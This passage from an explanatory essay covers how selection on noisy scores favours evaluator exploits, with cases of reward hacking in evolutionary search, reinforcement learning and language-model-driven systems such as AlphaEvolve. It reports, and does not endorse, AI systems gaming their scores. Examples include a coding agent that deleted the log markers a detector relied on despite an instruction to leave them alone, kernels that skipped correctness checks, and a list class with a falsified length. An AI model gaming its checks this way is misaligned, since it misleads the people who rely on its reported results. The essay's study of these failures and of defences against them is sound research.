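Comparing a candidate of quality 1 with one of quality 0 shows why large errors matter. To reach a score of 10, the first needs an error of at least 9, and the second needs at least 10. The table shows how many times more likely the better candidate is to reach various scores. The exponential error has an average of 1. For the power-law error, the chance of exceeding *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−2.5</sup>.

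| Score to reach | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If errors in the score are normally distributed, large errors are so rare that a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. If they are exponentially distributed, the evidence stops getting stronger once scores pass a certain point. If they follow a power law, the evidence eventually gets weaker as scores rise, because almost every very high score comes from a huge error that could have affected any candidate, good or bad.

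El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results that match this pattern. If the error is normally distributed, quality keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. If quality has an upper limit and the error is exponential, quality rises to a plateau. If the error follows a power law instead, quality rises, then falls back to the average for unselected candidates.

They offer a rough guide to where the harm begins in the power-law case. If *ρ* is the correlation between score and quality, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

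$$\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}.$$

For a correlation of 0.99, the guide gives 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A genetic algorithm that returns one candidate out of 10,000 is far more selective than that. But the guide doesn't always apply. In one of their examples, where both quality and error followed a power law, the harm began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million. If very high quality is more common than very large error, strict selection works extremely well.

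In practice, people seldom know how common very large errors are. Even if none appear among 1,000 random candidates, the true rate could still be one in 500, and at that rate a large search would find many.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is also doubtful, since a fault may favour bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that in the worst case, where the lowest-quality candidates have the most extreme errors, stricter selection can lower quality without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a version of the theory that doesn't require independence.

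El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content and adjusts to its users' replies. The test assumed that what users had already seen affected their tastes only slightly, when in fact it affected them a lot. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. The researchers chose these numbers for illustration and don't claim the example as compelling evidence about real systems.

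### Equal scores, different behaviour

A score can also be accurate without showing that the problem was solved, because the test may cover only some of the situations that matter. Suppose a controller has to answer yes or no in 20 situations, and the test covers 12 of them. A controller with a perfect score may give any combination of answers in the other eight, so 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 different controllers get a perfect score, and only one of them is right in all 20 situations. Measuring the 12 answers more precisely doesn't help, because all 256 controllers give the same 12 answers.

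In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of network several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data, but they could differ noticeably under other conditions, such as on photographs from a type of camera that the training data didn't include. The researchers used the term underspecification for this problem, where ordinary test scores give no basis for choosing between the networks.

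A genetic algorithm has the same problem, because selection can't distinguish between candidates with equal scores. Which of them the algorithm returns depends on the random draws, the encoding and how common each kind of solution is. This is how the light-seeking robots came to spin. Thompson's candidate circuits differed in a similar way, since those that did well on one patch of silicon did better or worse on another.

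The untested answers aren't purely a matter of chance, though, because a short program that gets 12 answers right may well use a rule that also covers the other eight. The encoding and the operators make some rules much easier to find than others. Whether those rules are the right ones depends on how well the encoding and operators people chose fit the problem, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

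### Is this special to evolution?

The calculations above apply to anyone who scores many candidates and keeps the best, including a person who tries 1,000 designs by hand, because they don't involve mutation or recombination. So we would expect other methods to find exploits too.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, mostly from outside evolutionary search. Many come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For 16 of the cases, the researchers involved gave a new first-hand account. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both this collection and the earlier one of stories from digital evolution.

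In one well-known case, a program had to race a boat in the game CoastRunners, and its reward was the game's score. The boat could also earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

Another program controlled the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable, which some of the physicists had thought impossible, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team retrained the program without those coils, and it still worked. Like Thompson's circuit, the first solution used real physics in a way no engineer had planned.

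Exploits can also appear without any trial and error. A network called CycleGAN learned by gradient descent to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs. A map has far less detail than a photograph, so an accurate reconstruction should have been impossible. The network encoded the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. For example, one photograph had black dots on a white roof. The map showed plain grey there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

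Different methods sometimes find nearly the same trick. Sumeet Batra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated humanoid to move in many different ways, and removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell over. They expected no gait to keep both feet off the ground, but the humanoid dropped down and slid along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues compare this to the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, and treat the similarity as evidence that such behaviour doesn't depend on the method. They are partly right, but Batra's method kept a collection of gaits sorted by how long each foot touched the ground, as MAP-Elites had done for the six-legged robot. Both methods were therefore searching for a gait with no foot contact, which explains part of the resemblance.

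Genetic algorithms and gradient descent differ mainly in which exploits they can find. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, so it is unlikely to find an exploit that works only after a sudden jump, such as the force that grew until the computer recorded it as zero. A genetic algorithm can find such an exploit by chance. But gradient descent can adjust millions of weights together. CycleGAN's hidden pattern required this coordination, which would be very hard to achieve by mutating weights and keeping the better results.

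A program's earlier training can also affect whether it exploits flaws in the scoring. Researchers trained a program to play Minecraft by first imitating videos of people and then learning from rewards. It found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which still earned the reward. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games didn't do this. The researchers suspected that this version was better at basic crafting and so reached later rewards that required real tools.

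A stronger search can also reveal an exploit that weaker ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. A new method was recorded as succeeding 40 per cent of the time, an unprecedented rate, but its program had learned to stay on the first level and eat a monster that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made other monsters change their appearance at random. The scoring code counted a success when a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle. This fault had always been in the code, but the researchers suggested that their method explored more deeply than earlier ones and so came across rarer parts of the game.

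Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their cases show that it occurs across many methods, but like the earlier collection of surprising stories, they can't show how often it happens or whether evolution produces more exploits than reinforcement learning does.

### The safety argument from evolved circuits

Some writers on AI safety have drawn a more general warning from the evolved circuits. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used them to illustrate how a search can satisfy its user's formal criterion in a way the user never intended. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes his mention of the evolved radio as a passing reference. Nate Soares developed the point in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In its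 strongest form, the argument runs like this:

1. A search keeps whatever raises the score, including effects that its designers never considered.
2. The score doesn't reveal which conditions a solution depends on.
3. People can test a solution only under a limited range of conditions, and they tend to leave out whatever they think is irrelevant.
4. The conditions in which they use the solution may differ in one of those respects.
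5. Therefore, without an understanding of why the solution works, a high score gives no assurance that it will work in new conditions.

Physical experiments and simulations support the first premise well. The second is true of the score, though people can sometimes discover the conditions afterwards, as Thompson and Layzell largely did for the tone detector.

Soares uses the radio to support the third premise. He argues that if Bird and Layzell had first tried their search on a virtual circuit board without radio effects, they wouldn't have noticed that it could fail. His point is about testing the search rather than a single circuit. A finished radio circuit would have failed on the virtual board immediately, because there was no signal to receive. But a search that had produced a thousand good oscillators there could still have produced a radio on its first run in the laboratory.

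Physical tests are less limited than the third premise suggests, because they include conditions that nobody thought of. Layzell hadn't planned to test how his oscillators responded to a soldering iron, but unplugging the iron nearby showed that some were fragile. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the solution is used. A robot that works outdoors encounters new conditions every day, but a circuit that stays in one room at a steady temperature may never do so.

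The conclusion is stronger than the premises or Soares's own claim. He calls extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient" for confidence in machines smarter than people, and also wants an understanding of the search process. On his view, testing could still give some assurance. There are three main replies to the stronger conclusion.

**Wide testing can justify trust.** If a solution passes *n* independent tests drawn from the conditions in which people will use it, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that is 0.1 per cent, and nobody needs to know how the solution works. The tests must have played no part in choosing the solution. A candidate that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so about five out of 100 such candidates will pass. The calculation also assumes that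 conditions stay the same, and the safety argument is that they may not. Testing therefore justifies trust best in cases like the ST5 antenna, where tests can cover everything that matters. Even there, the engineers used a well-established theory of how antennas radiate to decide which conditions to test.

**Some evolved solutions generalise well.** Harvey's best single-target robot coped with unfamiliar targets, and tit for tat does well against many opponents. Even Thompson's circuit got worse only gradually outside the temperatures in which it evolved. But experimenters couldn't tell from the search scores which solutions were robust. They found out by testing the solutions further or working out how they behaved.

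**Designed systems also fail in unforeseen ways.** Many exploits in evolutionary search used faults in software that people had designed, such as simulators and test scripts. The simulation model in Smith and Winkler's paper on disappointment also had an error, which a reader pointed out. They had reported an average disappointment of 0.22 for the three options one standard deviation apart, but the correct figure is 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Engineers also try many versions of a design and keep the one that tests best, so the optimizer's curse applies to them too.

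This last reply shows that understanding is no guarantee, but a design usually comes with reasons that other people can check. An engineer who uses a clock can explain that the circuit works as long as every voltage settles between ticks, and can calculate how hot the chip may get before that stops being true. The reasons may be wrong, but people can use them to predict what will happen in conditions that nobody has tested. An evolved solution has no such explanation until somebody works one out.

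Soares also argues that if simple genetic searches cause this problem, smarter-than-human searches will cause a much larger one. The NetHack case and the arithmetic of rare exploits give this some support, because a more powerful search finds more of an evaluator's faults. But more search also finds better real solutions when large errors are rare enough. Which effect is larger depends on both the evaluator and the power of the search, so we can't tell from the evolved circuits alone how serious the problem would be for a much more capable system.

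## Do evolutionary systems built on language models still exploit their evaluators?

Yes, these systems still exploit their evaluators. In several recent ones, a language model writes the changes that random mutation and crossover used to make. A language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text and program code from a huge number of examples. Those examples include writing about programming, and often about the problem itself, so the model's changes are far more likely to be useful than random ones. But selection still depends only on the score, and users keep finding programs that score highly without doing the job.

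### The loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a good example. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, explain that the user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that the system can't modify. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop that follows:

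1. The system keeps a store of programs and their scores.
2. It selects some of the better-scoring programs as parents.
3. It puts the parents into a prompt (the text that the language model receives), together with the description of the problem and any advice from the user.
4. The language model writes a changed version of a program.
5. The evaluator runs the new program within a fixed time limit and calculates its score.
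6. The new program goes into the store with its score, and the system returns to step 2.

The model may combine ideas from several parents, but nothing forces it to, as crossover would.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them in a line, on a grid that has three positions in each direction and lines that wrap round at the edges. Any two points on the grid have exactly one third point on their line, so a computer can check the result by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point is not in the set.

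| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model changes | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Programs the model has to write | Millions | Thousands |
| Number of scores | One | One or several |

Both systems search among programs rather than among the objects they produce. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. An ordinary local search would add or remove one of the 1,225 possible links at a time. The best network is very regular, so a short program can generate it. A search among programs may therefore reach it while avoiding many irregular networks that no single change can improve.

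But calling a language model takes far more computation than adding a link, so AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that do the searching themselves. Each program has a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. Later programs can start from the best object so far. A run may begin with programs that search widely and end with ones that make fine adjustments.

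### Two results and how people checked them

One of AlphaEvolve's problems asks for the largest number *C* that satisfies

$$\max_{-1/2\le t\le 1/2}\int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx\;\ge\; C\left(\int_{-1/4}^{1/4} f(x)\,dx\right)^2$$

for every function *f* that is never negative. Any single function puts an upper limit on *C*, because *C* can't be larger than the left side divided by the squared integral on the right. If *f* is 1 between −1/4 and 1/4 and 0 elsewhere, the left side is 1/2 and the squared integral is 1/4, so *C* is at most 2. A cleverer choice gives π/2, or about 1.571, and the record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992. After the researchers told AlphaEvolve about a numerical method that others had used on the problem, it found functions that lowered the limit to 1.5032. The true value could still be as low as 1.28.

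Checking such a record doesn't require understanding the evolved program. If *f* is a row of flat steps of equal width, the graph of the integral on the left against *t* is made of straight segments, so its maximum lies at a corner. A computer can find the exact maximum by calculating the value at every corner.

Another result was harder to check, because it had to hold for infinitely many cases. Take a grid of *p* by *p* by *p* points, where *p* is a prime number and lines again wrap round. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how few points it needs. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that builds small Kakeya sets for any *p*, and its score was their average relative size over many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it found sets with

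$$\frac{p^3}{4}+\frac{7p^2}{8}-\frac{1}{8}$$

points, which is 697 of the 2,197 points when *p* = 13. The improvement is slight, since the best earlier bound had the same first two terms and differed only in a smaller one.

The score covered only the primes tested, and a pattern that holds for those might fail for others. So the researchers gave the program to Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, which produced a formula for the size of the sets and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

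### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and set out to report both successes and failures. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Because these results include failures, they are much better evidence than a list of new records. Some of the problems already had known answers, though, and the researchers say that traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They think the main advantage is scale, because preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

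People's knowledge still made a large difference. AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, it searched for small Nikodym sets, close relatives of Kakeya sets. Without hints, it didn't come close to the best known size. When the researchers told it only that sets of that size existed, it immediately found much smaller sets than before and eventually matched the known result.

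They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the evaluator. One cause was checking a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

$$(x-0.05)^2-0.001$$

passes at every one of these points but is negative between about 0.018 and 0.082. A search that gains from negative values will tend to hide them in such gaps. Another cause was an evaluator that relied on answers from a cheap language model, since a program could score well whenever the model made a mistake.

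### A list with a false length

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 11 mathematicians as they ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The researchers describe exploits as a frequent failure. One participant said the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length".

This is possible because Python finds the length of a list by running code that belongs to the list, and a program can define a new kind of list with different code. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for every sphere in a list. A list of three spheres whose code returns a length of a million would get a million points. The account is one participant's description of one program, so the details may have been different. But it suggests how a candidate can get a false score from an evaluation function without editing it, if the function runs code that the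 candidate supplied.

Before each experiment, an automatic reviewer checked the set-up for known types of exploit, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search. In another project, AlphaEvolve could change only one function, which turned a fixed list of numbers into a ranking. Even there, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that visual displays of the results helped the mathematicians notice when a perfect score came from weak tests or faulty scoring.

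Some of the difficulty comes from the need for partial credit. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible, but the search stalled because the score didn't show whether a new idea was nearly right. Giving credit for cutting most of the edges could help, but the participant pointed out that it could also lead the search in the wrong direction, because solutions that cut 99 per cent of the edges are very different from those that cut all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge as a compromise.

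### A policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). This store, the key-value cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which entries to delete. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search to write such policies. They scored each policy by how well the model answered questions after the deletion.

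A policy that must delete 88 per cent of a 4,096-token cache can keep about 491 entries. The candidate programs ranked the entries by importance and then kept the top *k*. In one run, the language model left out the code that selects the top *k*, so the program returned every entry. It scored very high because it discarded no information. The evaluator had not checked how many entries the program returned, so Poudel and colleagues changed it to reject any policy that kept the wrong number.

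With 88 per cent of the cache deleted, their final policy scored 84.6 on a standard test with one model, while the best existing method they tested scored 69.2. But evolution contributed little to the last stage. The researchers had changed the information available to the programs, the amount of compression and the starting program, and the new starting program already scored about 91.2 on their development test. The search changed two of the program's three weights, from 0.60 to 0.55 and from 0.25 to 0.30, which added about 0.2 points.

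### Two exploits from 2025

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana reported that many kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as before. After outsiders tested some of them, the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Such an evaluator typically runs a trusted program and the new kernel, then compares their outputs. If the kernel returns a block of memory that still holds the trusted program's answer, the outputs match even though the kernel has calculated nothing.

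The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented the same year, evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and test software. Each agent could also rewrite its own code. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that didn't falsely claim to have run tests. Their detector relied on special markers in the agent's log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. Unlike AlphaEvolve's users, these researchers had left part of the evaluator where the agents could change it.

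### How often does the winner cheat?

These examples were again selected, so they can't show how often systems exploit their evaluators. An audit at IBM Research comes closer. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of each of the 15 combinations. They reran the best programs and checked whether each had actually done its task.

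In one task, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished quickly. The highest-scoring program got five times the score of ordinary sampling by scheduling only three transactions. In another task, a program had to plan cheap data transfers between computing centres. The simulator took prices from the submitted plan, not from the real network, so a program could lower its costs by submitting false prices. Rerunning such a program gave the same low cost, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the exploit.

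An exploit ranked first in three of the 15 combinations. An exploit would have ranked first in another three if the evaluator for one task hadn't excluded incomplete solutions. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked outputs properly, and the audit found no exploits there. Five tasks are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that an exploit can easily rank first when the evaluator is weak, even in tasks that other researchers use for comparisons.

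### What changes when the variations are informed?

A random change to the text of a program usually breaks it. A language model can replace an entire method with another and still produce a program that runs, so each attempt can make a much larger change. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a cheap one on the problem of the constant *C*. The cheap model needed about twice as many attempts but still beat the old record for less money, a few dollars in total. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally included a cheap one, possibly because a weaker model adds variety.

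The same knowledge also lets language models find exploits that random edits would almost never produce. The cache policy's exploit needed no such knowledge, since it was a single deletion of the kind that GenProg makes. But the list with a false length required knowing how Python finds a length and writing several lines that work together. Bäuerle and colleagues think that exploits in AlphaEvolve can be particularly ingenious for this reason, and Dharna and colleagues write that modern models can "supercharge" old kinds of failure. Both views rest on experience with particular systems. A direct test would run random edits and a language model against the same faulty evaluator and count the exploits each one found.

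A language model could also make exploits rarer, because its prompt describes what the user wants, while random mutation has no such guidance. Most of its changes may well be genuine attempts at the task. But *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that selection spreads exploits, so even a few can undo this advantage. In the worst of the transaction-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues audited, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

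Evolving programs that themselves run searches can make evaluator exploits more likely, because each program submits many objects for scoring. If 100 programs each try a million objects, the evaluator scores 100 million objects, so the search can find much rarer exploits than it could with only 100 evaluations.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

A language model can also write useful programs without evolution, so the fair baseline is to ask the same model for many independent programs and keep the best. Researchers usually have both methods generate the same number of programs, but Oved and colleagues point out that evolution then uses many more tokens. Its prompts contain earlier programs, which get longer as the search proceeds, while a prompt for an independent program contains only the task description. An evolved program used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent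 one about 4,000 to 6,000.

After removing the exploits, they compared the methods again, giving each the same number of tokens. The table gives the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score, as a range across the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | Independent programs for the price of one evolved program | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
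| Packing circles in a square | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution was 23 to 28 per cent ahead on this problem and at most 5 per cent ahead in the other 12 combinations. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good program for the Heilbronn problem keeps improving it, while on the other tasks starting afresh works almost as well.

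They attribute much of evolution's reputation to unequal budgets, but their own figures suggest that exploits mattered more. Equalizing the budgets lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. Removing the program that scheduled three transactions lowered the ratio for that combination from 5.06 to 1.02. Equalizing the budgets had left that ratio at 5.06 because the search found the exploit early, using few tokens.

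A small lead can also matter. AlphaEvolve set a mathematical record of 1.5032 that beat the old one by only about 0.4 per cent. The comparison also stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when evolution was still improving and sampling had levelled off on most tasks. The complete evolutionary runs for each combination used 194 million tokens on average. Oved and colleagues therefore treat their margins as lower limits. Most of the results come from one small language model, though a second model gave the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks. The three systems included OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, but not AlphaEvolve itself.

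Hill climbing with a language model falls between the two. In a 2026 paper cited by Oved and colleagues, Beck, Ogren and Kobren argue for dropping the population and repeatedly sampling changes to the best verified program. Any test of whether a population helps should include this method, since a hill climber beat the genetic algorithm by a factor of ten on one Royal Road function.

### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

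Evolutionary search can also change the language model itself. Companies usually adjust a trained model with reinforcement learning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies instead, a family of methods that goes back to Rechenberg. They made *N* = 30 copies of a model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and measured the rewards. Then they moved the original weights by the rule

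$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n\,\varepsilon_n .$$

Here *θ* is the weights, *ε<sub>n</sub>* is the noise in copy *n* before scaling, and *R<sub>n</sub>* is that copy's reward, adjusted so that the 30 rewards average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The constant *α* sets the step size. The update therefore moves the weights towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly.

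Their evidence on exploits comes from one task and one model with about 7 billion weights. The task was to give short answers, and the reward was

$$R=-\left|\text{length of the answer}-\text{length of the shortest correct answer}\right|.$$

For "Name one primary color", the answer "Red" gets the maximum reward of 0, but so does any other string of three characters. With GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols when the researchers applied little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. Raising the penalty stopped this. The researchers saw no such exploits with evolution strategies, even though they used no penalty. They ran each of two settings four times.

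Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of models rather than a single one, so an exploit that works only with very precise weights gains little. Suppose an honest model and all its noisy copies earn 0.9. An exploiting model earns 1, but only half its copies keep the exploit, and the rest earn 0.2. Its copies average 0.6, so the method favours the honest model. If 95 per cent of the copies keep the exploit, they average 0.96, and the method favours the exploiting model. The method therefore protects against fragile exploits but not robust ones. Always returning an empty list, as GenProg's sorting program did, seems robust, and nobody has shown that exploits in language models are usually fragile.

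Readers made similar objections in a forum discussion of *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a post that summarises the paper. One pointed out that evolution strategies and reinforcement learning both estimate the direction that increases the average reward, so a large difference in exploits would be surprising. Another argued that a single exploiting copy with a huge reward would pull the weights towards itself. Suppose 29 copies earn 1 and one earns 100. With the settings that Qiu and colleagues used on another task, the exploiting copy's adjusted reward is √29, or about 5.4, and one step moves the weights about 9 per cent of the way towards it. The post also says that evolution strategies produced "a couple of examples" of exploits, while the paper reports none.

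*Evolution Strategies at Scale* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026, with the claim about exploits still in its abstract. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes another advantage claimed for evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues had found that their models' answers stayed close to those of the original model, which suggested that the models had kept their earlier abilities. The later paper argues that they hadn't properly analysed how a model deteriorates as training continues, and it reports that evolution strategies make models forget. It doesn't test for exploits, but a commenter on the forum proposed doing so directly by taking a model that has learned an exploit, adding noise to its weights, and measuring how quickly the reward falls.

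## How can shortcuts be prevented or caught?

No known method rules out every shortcut or exploit, but experimenters can make many of them score badly and look for the rest before anyone relies on the result. Most of the repairs described so far came after a search had gone wrong. Karl Sims, for instance, let his creatures settle before he measured their speed because he had seen them fall over. More general methods are meant to handle faults that nobody has seen yet.

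### Varying the conditions during the search

A candidate can safely rely on a detail only if that detail is present every time the candidate is scored. Suppose circuit A uses a quirk of one chip, and scores 1.0 on that chip but 0.6 on any other, while circuit B scores 0.9 on every chip. A search that tests only on the chip with the quirk keeps A. If the search instead averages each circuit's score over ten chips, including that one, A gets (1.0 + 9 × 0.6)/10 = 0.64 and B gets 0.9, so the search keeps B.

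After his tone experiment, Thompson planned to do this with about ten chips of the same model, taken from separate batches so that they differed as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary too. All the chips could test a circuit at the same time, so the search would be no slower. He had some reason for optimism, since the original population had adapted to a new patch of silicon in only 100 generations, but he admitted that success wasn't certain because ten chips can't cover every combination of conditions. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), Thompson reported that such testing was feasible and called the first results encouraging but preliminary. Thompson and Layzell continued the work in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

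Nick Jakobi applied the same idea to simulators. His first Khepera simulator copied the real robot as closely as possible, but in 1997 he proposed "minimal simulations", which model only the few features that a behaviour needs and vary everything else at random between trials. In one experiment, a Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The robot needs walls and a lamp to do this, but it shouldn't need a corridor of a particular length. If the length never changes, a controller can succeed by turning after a fixed time. Changing the length in every trial makes that controller usually turn too early or too late, while one that detects the junction still works.

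Controllers that did reliably well in this simulation also did the task on the real robot. In a second experiment, evolved controllers steered a robot towards a triangle rather than a square in very noisy conditions. Jakobi suggested that a simulation built this way could be very inaccurate and still produce working controllers. Two tasks are little evidence for such a bold claim, but the experiments do show that a simulator needn't be realistic in every respect.

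The amount of noise also has to vary between trials, so that a controller can't rely on it. In Jakobi's earlier tests, one network had come to rely on the simulator's extra noise.

Varied tests are useful for software too. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to evolve rules for renting cheap cloud computers that may become unavailable at any moment. Rules scored on a single pattern of availability did worse on new workloads, and scoring them on more varied patterns reduced the problem.

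Each candidate then needs more trials, and a solution that works everywhere may be harder to find than one that works in a single place. Even with more trials, some shortcuts can be missed, because somebody has to decide what to vary. A factor that nobody has thought of stays the same in every trial, so a candidate can depend on it without losing a point.

Physical tests have a partial advantage here because chips from different batches differ in ways that nobody has listed, and swapping the chip varies those factors too. But ten circuit boards in one laboratory still share the same mains supply and stray radio waves, so Layzell's evolved radio could have scored well on all ten.

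### Checking against reality during the search

A few tests on the real machine can reveal a factor that the simulator leaves out, even if nobody knows what it is. Physical tests are slow, so Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux tested only a few candidates on the robot and used the results to estimate how well the others would transfer.

The transferability approach gives each candidate two main scores, one for its performance in simulation and one that estimates the gap between its simulated and real behaviour. Occasionally the search picks a candidate that behaves unlike those already tested, runs it on the robot and measures the gap. It then estimates the gap for untested candidates from the tested ones that behave most like them.

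One simple estimate is an average weighted by closeness:

$$\hat D(x)=\frac{\sum_i D_i/d(x,x_i)^2}{\sum_i 1/d(x,x_i)^2}.$$

Here *D<sub>i</sub>* is the measured gap for tested candidate *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *d* is the difference in behaviour between *x<sub>i</sub>* and the new candidate *x*. Suppose one tested gait had a gap of 0.9 and another 0.1. A new gait at distance 1 from the first and 3 from the second gets an estimated gap of 0.82, so the search treats it as unlikely to work well on the real robot.

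The search keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both scores, rather than adding the scores together. This leaves a range of gaits, from fast but doubtful to slower and dependable. The range is useful because the gaits that score highest in simulation are often the ones that exploit the simulation's errors.

Koos and colleagues tried the method on a four-legged walking robot with eight motors and on a small wheeled robot in a maze. For both, they found controllers that worked well in reality after about ten physical experiments. Ten evaluations of the length Jakobi used would take less than seven minutes.

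The estimate can be unreliable because it is based on only a few measurements. Two gaits may look alike in simulation even though only one of them triggers a fault, and the method could then give both the same estimate. It also doesn't check whether the behavior is wanted, only whether the robot does the same thing in reality as in simulation, so a tall creature that falls over in both would transfer perfectly.

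*Janus* (2026) describes a related method for programs whose real evaluation takes a lot of resources. A language model writes substitute evaluators that use fewer resources, and the system adjusts their parameters to fit the real outcomes collected so far. The system also records how often each substitute ranked candidates in the wrong order, and passes those errors to the language model when it writes new ones. A candidate that exploits a substitute can therefore provide evidence against it, but only if the system also runs the real evaluation on that candidate.

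### Tests that evolve

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative as candidates improve. In 1990 the computer designer Danny Hillis had this problem when he evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each one takes two positions in a list and swaps the numbers there if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, a network can compare the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. Hillis wanted to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible.

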